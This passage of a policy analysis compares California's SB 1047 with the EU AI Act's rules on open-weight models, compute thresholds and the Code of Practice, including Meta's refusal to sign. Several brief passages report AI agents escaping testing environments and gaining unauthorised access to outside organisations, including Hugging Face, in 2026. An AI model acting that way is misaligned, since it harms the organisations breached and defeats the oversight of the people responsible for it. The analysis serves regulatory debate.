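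Meta also complained that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. The Assembly committee answered that the assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures the developers already said they followed. That addresses the charge that the tests were new, but developers still wouldn't know what score is good enough.

In part G of its letter, a16z argued that SB 1047 favoured closed models. It said the draft offered open-source developers no specific benefits and set up an advisory committee whose guidelines could only add to their burdens. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which that committee would have advised, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. The final bill's shutdown duty was lighter for open-weight developers because it did not cover copies held by others. But the duty to guard against dangerous modifications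 remained much harder for them to meet than for companies that keep their weights private.

Some opponents barely changed their case after the August amendments. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill warned that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect". The sentence is nearly identical to one Goldman quotes from a June a16z letter, written before the amendments changed the bill's provisions on fine-tuning and shutdown.

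### Hugging Face's position on SB 1047

On 8 August 2024, a week before the amendments to the bill, Hugging Face signed a joint letter to Wiener with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models. In the letter, published by Mozilla (2024), the three organisations asked for major changes but did not ask legislators to reject the bill. They praised its plan for a public computing cluster and called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation".

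The three organisations objected that "reasonable assurance" was vague, and that developers would have to name tests that would prove a model safe, especially for derivatives. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison works for ordinary misuse, but SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

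Hugging Face expected start-ups, researchers and universities to pass the compute threshold before long, though the $100 million condition would have exempted most of them even if they did. It asked for a legal requirement to update the threshold regularly in consultation with the open-source community, so it should not be counted as an opponent of thresholds in general.

### The EU's one-third rule

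The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for modified models. Whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's original training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The one-billion-token fine-tune uses about one five-thousandth of that. To reach the one-third mark, a company would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, a third of what Meta used originally. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff under the guidelines is instead a third of the relevant tier's threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

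The April 2025 draft was much stricter. It set the threshold for modifiers at a third of the general-purpose threshold, which was 10^22 FLOP at the time, regardless of the original model's size. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on only 1.4 billion tokens would have exceeded that limit of about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The final rule raised the threshold for this model nearly 4,000-fold.

The draft also had a rule for the systemic-risk tier that added the compute of the base model and the modification together. Microsoft objected to this rule in its June 2025 paper. Suppose a base model was trained on 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^23 FLOP would bring the total above 10^25, and could face the duties of the top tier after contributing about 2% of the compute. Under the one-third rule, the same company would have to use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP before it counted as a provider.

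Adding compute together keeps two companies from avoiding a threshold by splitting a large training run, with the first stopping just below it. The one-third rule catches a large second stage but could miss a series of smaller stages by different companies. Calvin expected California courts to stop people from coordinating fine-tuning runs to evade SB 1047, but developers who each modified a model in turn without coordinating would not be evading the law.

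A relative threshold also treats the same amount of work differently depending on the base model. Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B took 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a modification using 10^23 FLOP exceeds its threshold. The same compute applied to Llama 3.1 405B is less than 1% of that model's threshold, even though the result is probably far more capable.

In the general tier, modifiers who exceed the compute threshold need to cover only the modification in their documentation and training summary. If the original is a systemic-risk model, they take on that tier's duties as well. Modifiers below the threshold have no provider duties for the modified model. This suits companies that adapt models, but compute is a poor guide to risk here because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. The EU therefore depends heavily on the original provider to consider such changes before release,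 much as SB 1047 would have done.

### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information about the model to companies that build on it. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still meet the Act's copyright requirements and publish a summary of their training data.

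To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts the model to research or non-commercial use, or requires companies with many users to get separate permission.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 has that kind of condition, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Its usage policy also denies companies based in the EU rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Microsoft said in a June 2025 paper that the licence does not qualify as open source. Microsoft competes with Meta and releases its own small Phi models under the permissive MIT licence, but its view is correct under the guidelines' criteria.

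The dispute matters in practice because the released Llama 4 models appear to be in the general tier. Meta reports 17 billion active parameters for both Scout and Maverick, with about 40 trillion and 22 trillion training tokens respectively. The usual formula gives 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, without counting the larger model that Meta used to help train them. An open-source licence would spare Meta the documentation duties only for models below 10^25 FLOP, so it makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which is above that threshold.

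In California, Hugging Face and its co-signatories wanted a broader definition of open models. Mozilla's letter asks the state to recognise the full range of openly available models, including those with legal or technical limits meant to keep their use safe and lawful. The EU's stricter test makes it harder for a company to claim the exemption while keeping commercial control of its model, but it can also exclude a developer who restricts a model for safety reasons.

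Hugging Face had argued for an open-source exemption well before the Act was final, in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, published in July 2023 with GitHub, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future. The coalition asked lawmakers to make clear that developing open-source components together and sharing them in public repositories does not by itself create duties under the Act. It also wanted requirements for "foundation models", then the term for large general models, to be proportionate and to take account of open-source development. The 10^25 threshold entered the negotiations later that year, so the paper doesn't show whether the coalition would have accepted it as the point where the exemption ends.

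The main argument for ending it there is that nobody can recall released weights. If a company discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can fix the flaw, block certain users or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous one can keep it. The Act's recitals similarly say that measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after an open-source release, which makes early notice to the Commission especially important.

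Supporters of open models reply that openness also has safety benefits. Mozilla notes in its letter that researchers and regulators can test open models more easily, and a16z makes the same point in part G. Outside testing helps find flaws but cannot remove them from copies already in circulation. The ease of outside testing is therefore a better argument for releasing models after thorough testing than for exempting the largest ones from testing requirements.

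These rules also apply to the newest open-weight releases. Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, as Mistral Large 2's did, Mistral has all the systemic-risk duties whatever the licence, unless it successfully contests the classification. The parameter count alone doesn't show whether the model exceeds the threshold, because training compute depends on how many parameters are active at a time.

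Meta, the company with the most at stake in the 2024 debate, has since become more cautious about releasing weights. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but not the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source because of the safety risks of superintelligence.

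## Why did Meta refuse to sign the EU Code of Practice when most of its rivals signed?

The AI Act describes the duties of model providers in broad terms. For example, a company in the systemic-risk tier must evaluate its model, but the Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and received more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code, but Meta announced on 18 July that it would not.

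### What signing changes

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every general-purpose model provider that signs, while the safety and security chapter matters only for the systemic-risk tier, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The transparency chapter centres on a form for documenting the model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy, respect paywalls and obey robots.txt files, which tell web crawlers what pages to skip. Under the 40-page safety chapter, they write a framework for managing systemic risks, assess each model under it and, by the time they release the model, send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

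The Act binds a company whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how the company shows that it complies. For signatories, enforcement focuses on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the Code's. Non-signatories may also get more requests for information and for access to their models.

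Signatories can withdraw at any time. They can also opt out of a chapter, in which case they lose the benefits of signing only for the duties that chapter covers.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan does not name any of these uncertainties or measures in the passages Kroet quotes in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

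Meta may have objected to the code's safety measures or its copyright chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety measures, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts the text of the copyright chapter.

| Duty under the Act | What signatories promise |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Have independent outsiders test it too, with some exceptions (Appendix 3.5) |
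| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2) |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Measure 9.3) |
| Keep the model secure | Encrypt unreleased parameters and check the backgrounds of staff who can access them, or achieve the same protection in other ways (Appendix 4) |
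| Have a copyright policy | Build in safeguards against output that infringes copyright (copyright chapter, Measure 1.4) |

Some of these only make an existing duty more precise. A reporting deadline, for instance, sets a date for something a company already has to do.

Other measures are harder to derive from the Act. A policy for complying with copyright law could deal only with how a company collects its training data, but Measure 1.4 also covers what the finished model produces. A company could assess its risks on its own, but Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and usually to a version with the fewest safeguards as well. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

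Kaplan's claim is most plausible for models still in development. Measure 4.2 covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, and it is still unclear whether the Act does too. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases. If the Act does not apply to such models, parts of the safety chapter do go beyond it. The drafters base their life-cycle approach on two of the Act's recitals, which help interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

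The European Commission says, in a general answer rather than a reply to Meta, that the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. This is legally correct, because signing is voluntary. In practice, the Code still affects companies that refuse, because the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet the Act and suggests comparing those measures with the Code.

### Does it create legal uncertainty?

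Kaplan also has a reasonable case that the Code creates legal uncertainty. The Safety and Security chapter requires many methods to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so the standard keeps moving. Companies set their own criteria for an acceptable risk and must justify them without knowing whether the AI Office will agree. Even full adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. The copyright chapter also says that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law, and it leaves signatories to check how each member state has implemented that law.

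The European Commission was not entirely clear about how lenient it would be. On one page, it promised that during the first year the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they hadn't yet implemented everything. On another, it said the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat them that way.

Some of the uncertainty remains. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis the European Commission published in October 2026, examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It finds the greatest need for clarification in Measure 8.1, which divides that responsibility among a company's board, executives and staff.

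But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a non-signatory faces the same broad duties under the Act without an agreed way of meeting them. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry thought the final Code left key questions unanswered.

If the safety chapter was the obstacle, Meta could also have signed only the Code's other two chapters. The safety chapter mattered mainly for Meta's future models, because the Llama 4 models it had released appear to be in the general tier and it had until August 2027 to bring the older Llama 3.1 405B into compliance.

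The safety chapter is harder in one respect and easier in others for a company that releases weights. Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that withstand "fine-tuning attacks", which raises the same problem for open weights as SB 1047 did, and one of the example safeguards is to withhold the weights at first. But the security commitments for a model end once its developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. Developers may also give outside evaluators access by publishing the weights. These details would have given Meta good grounds for a specific objection, but Kaplan's quoted remarks don't mention open models.

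### Who signed, and why

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by other means.

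Meta had still not signed, and neither had Nvidia, Huawei or Aramco, which according to Epoch AI also have models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Meta is therefore an exception among the best-known American and European developers, but not among all developers of large models.

OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Google had not announced a position when Meta refused, but was among the signatories two weeks later. The Paypers reported that Microsoft wanted to find a way to support the rules and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Microsoft signed even though it had asked for a higher systemic-risk threshold weeks earlier.

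The most telling comparison is with Mistral, which also releases some of its models openly but signed all three chapters. The Decoder reported that Mistral was among the European companies that had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, a request the Commission declined. Kaplan said that Meta shared European businesses' concerns that the rules would hold back AI in Europe, but Mistral's objection to the timetable evidently didn't stop it from signing.

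In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers marking and labelling what AI systems produce. Reinisch (2026), who heads Meta's public policy in Europe, presented this in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* as a continuation of labelling work that Meta began in February 2024. He also warned against adding "regulatory complexity for providers".

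The European Commission's November 2026 list for the labelling code includes Meta among the 103 signatories of the section for providers, but not among the 219 signatories of the section for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The code has no compute threshold and does not cover dangerous capabilities, so signing it does not soften Meta's position on the systemic-risk tier.

### Hugging Face wanted different risks and more openness

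Hugging Face is not on the Commission's list either, but it took part in the drafting and published its comments. It wanted developers to disclose more than the drafts required.

In its December 2024 comments on the first draft, Hugging Face supported the transparency rules and asked for more of the information to go to the public and to companies that build on models, not only to the AI Office. Its main criticism was that the list of systemic risks followed the priorities of a few large developers. Hugging Face thought harm was more likely to come from careless commercial use on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide computer outage. It wanted independent researchers to lead the work on risk and developers to supply them with information.

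By the third draft, in March 2025, developers had to assess four risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over a model

Hugging Face accepted that the first could be measured and reduced, but argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to test for the other three. Without one, it said, small and open developers could not show that they had done enough, while large companies could afford to produce something that looked adequate. It proposed making those three optional until the Code's first review. It also regretted that, under the draft, companies that build on models would not receive information on energy use and specific evaluations.

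The final Code kept all four risks. It requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. But Hugging Face got close to what it wanted on independent research with Measure 3.5, which covers access for outside evaluators. That measure is also one of those Meta could most easily call overreach.

In March 2025, Hugging Face described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. The incident makes it much harder to treat the risk as speculative, but it doesn't affect the separate objection that small developers lack agreed methods for testing for it.

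### Who bears the cost of compliance?

Andreessen Horowitz has argued that audits and certification favour companies with large legal teams. This reasoning holds for any cost that doesn't grow with the size of the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the safety chapter takes ten specialists at $200,000 a year each, or $2 million in total. At the 2024 price of about $3 per 10^18 operations, a model at the 10^25 threshold costs $30 million to train, so compliance adds about 7%, or 0.7% for a model trained with ten times as much computing power. Neither Kaplan, in his quoted remarks, nor Hugging Face, in its comments, quantified the burden.

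The usual reply is that the thresholds spare small companies. This is largely true of the safety chapter, since few small companies can spend $30 million on one training run. Those that spend that much get some relief. Samwald and colleagues let small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports, make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. A company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

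The reply is weaker for the other two chapters. A model at the general tier's 10^23 threshold costs only about $300,000 in computing power, but its provider still needs a copyright policy. Hugging Face complained that the third draft no longer made clear when small companies would be exempt from the copyright measures. The final version of the copyright chapter calls for measures proportionate to a provider's size, which helps small companies but doesn't exempt them outright.

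The safety chapter could also reach more small companies over time. Its lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or find criteria other than compute. Hugging Face had already doubted the 5-to-15 figure, because small teams were building systems that performed as well as the best ones.

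None of this helps Meta much, since it can easily afford the staff. Kaplan argued that the rules would "stunt European companies" that build on frontier models. But most of those companies would have no provider duties, so they would suffer mainly if Meta and others withheld their models from Europe. Meta had already done this with its multimodal Llama 4 models three months before the final Code came out.

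### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies but said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

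Companies that signed the code still face scrutiny. Asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the Commission had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. Bot Mutiny reports that it had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The requests covered the hack of Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. An open letter that month urged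 the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The letter also noted that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, a weakness that remains even when a company signs the Code.

Less is known about how the Commission treats companies that did not sign the code. In August it also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only 21 companies on the September list had signed the copyright chapter, so the recipients very probably included non-signatories. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had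 contacted them.
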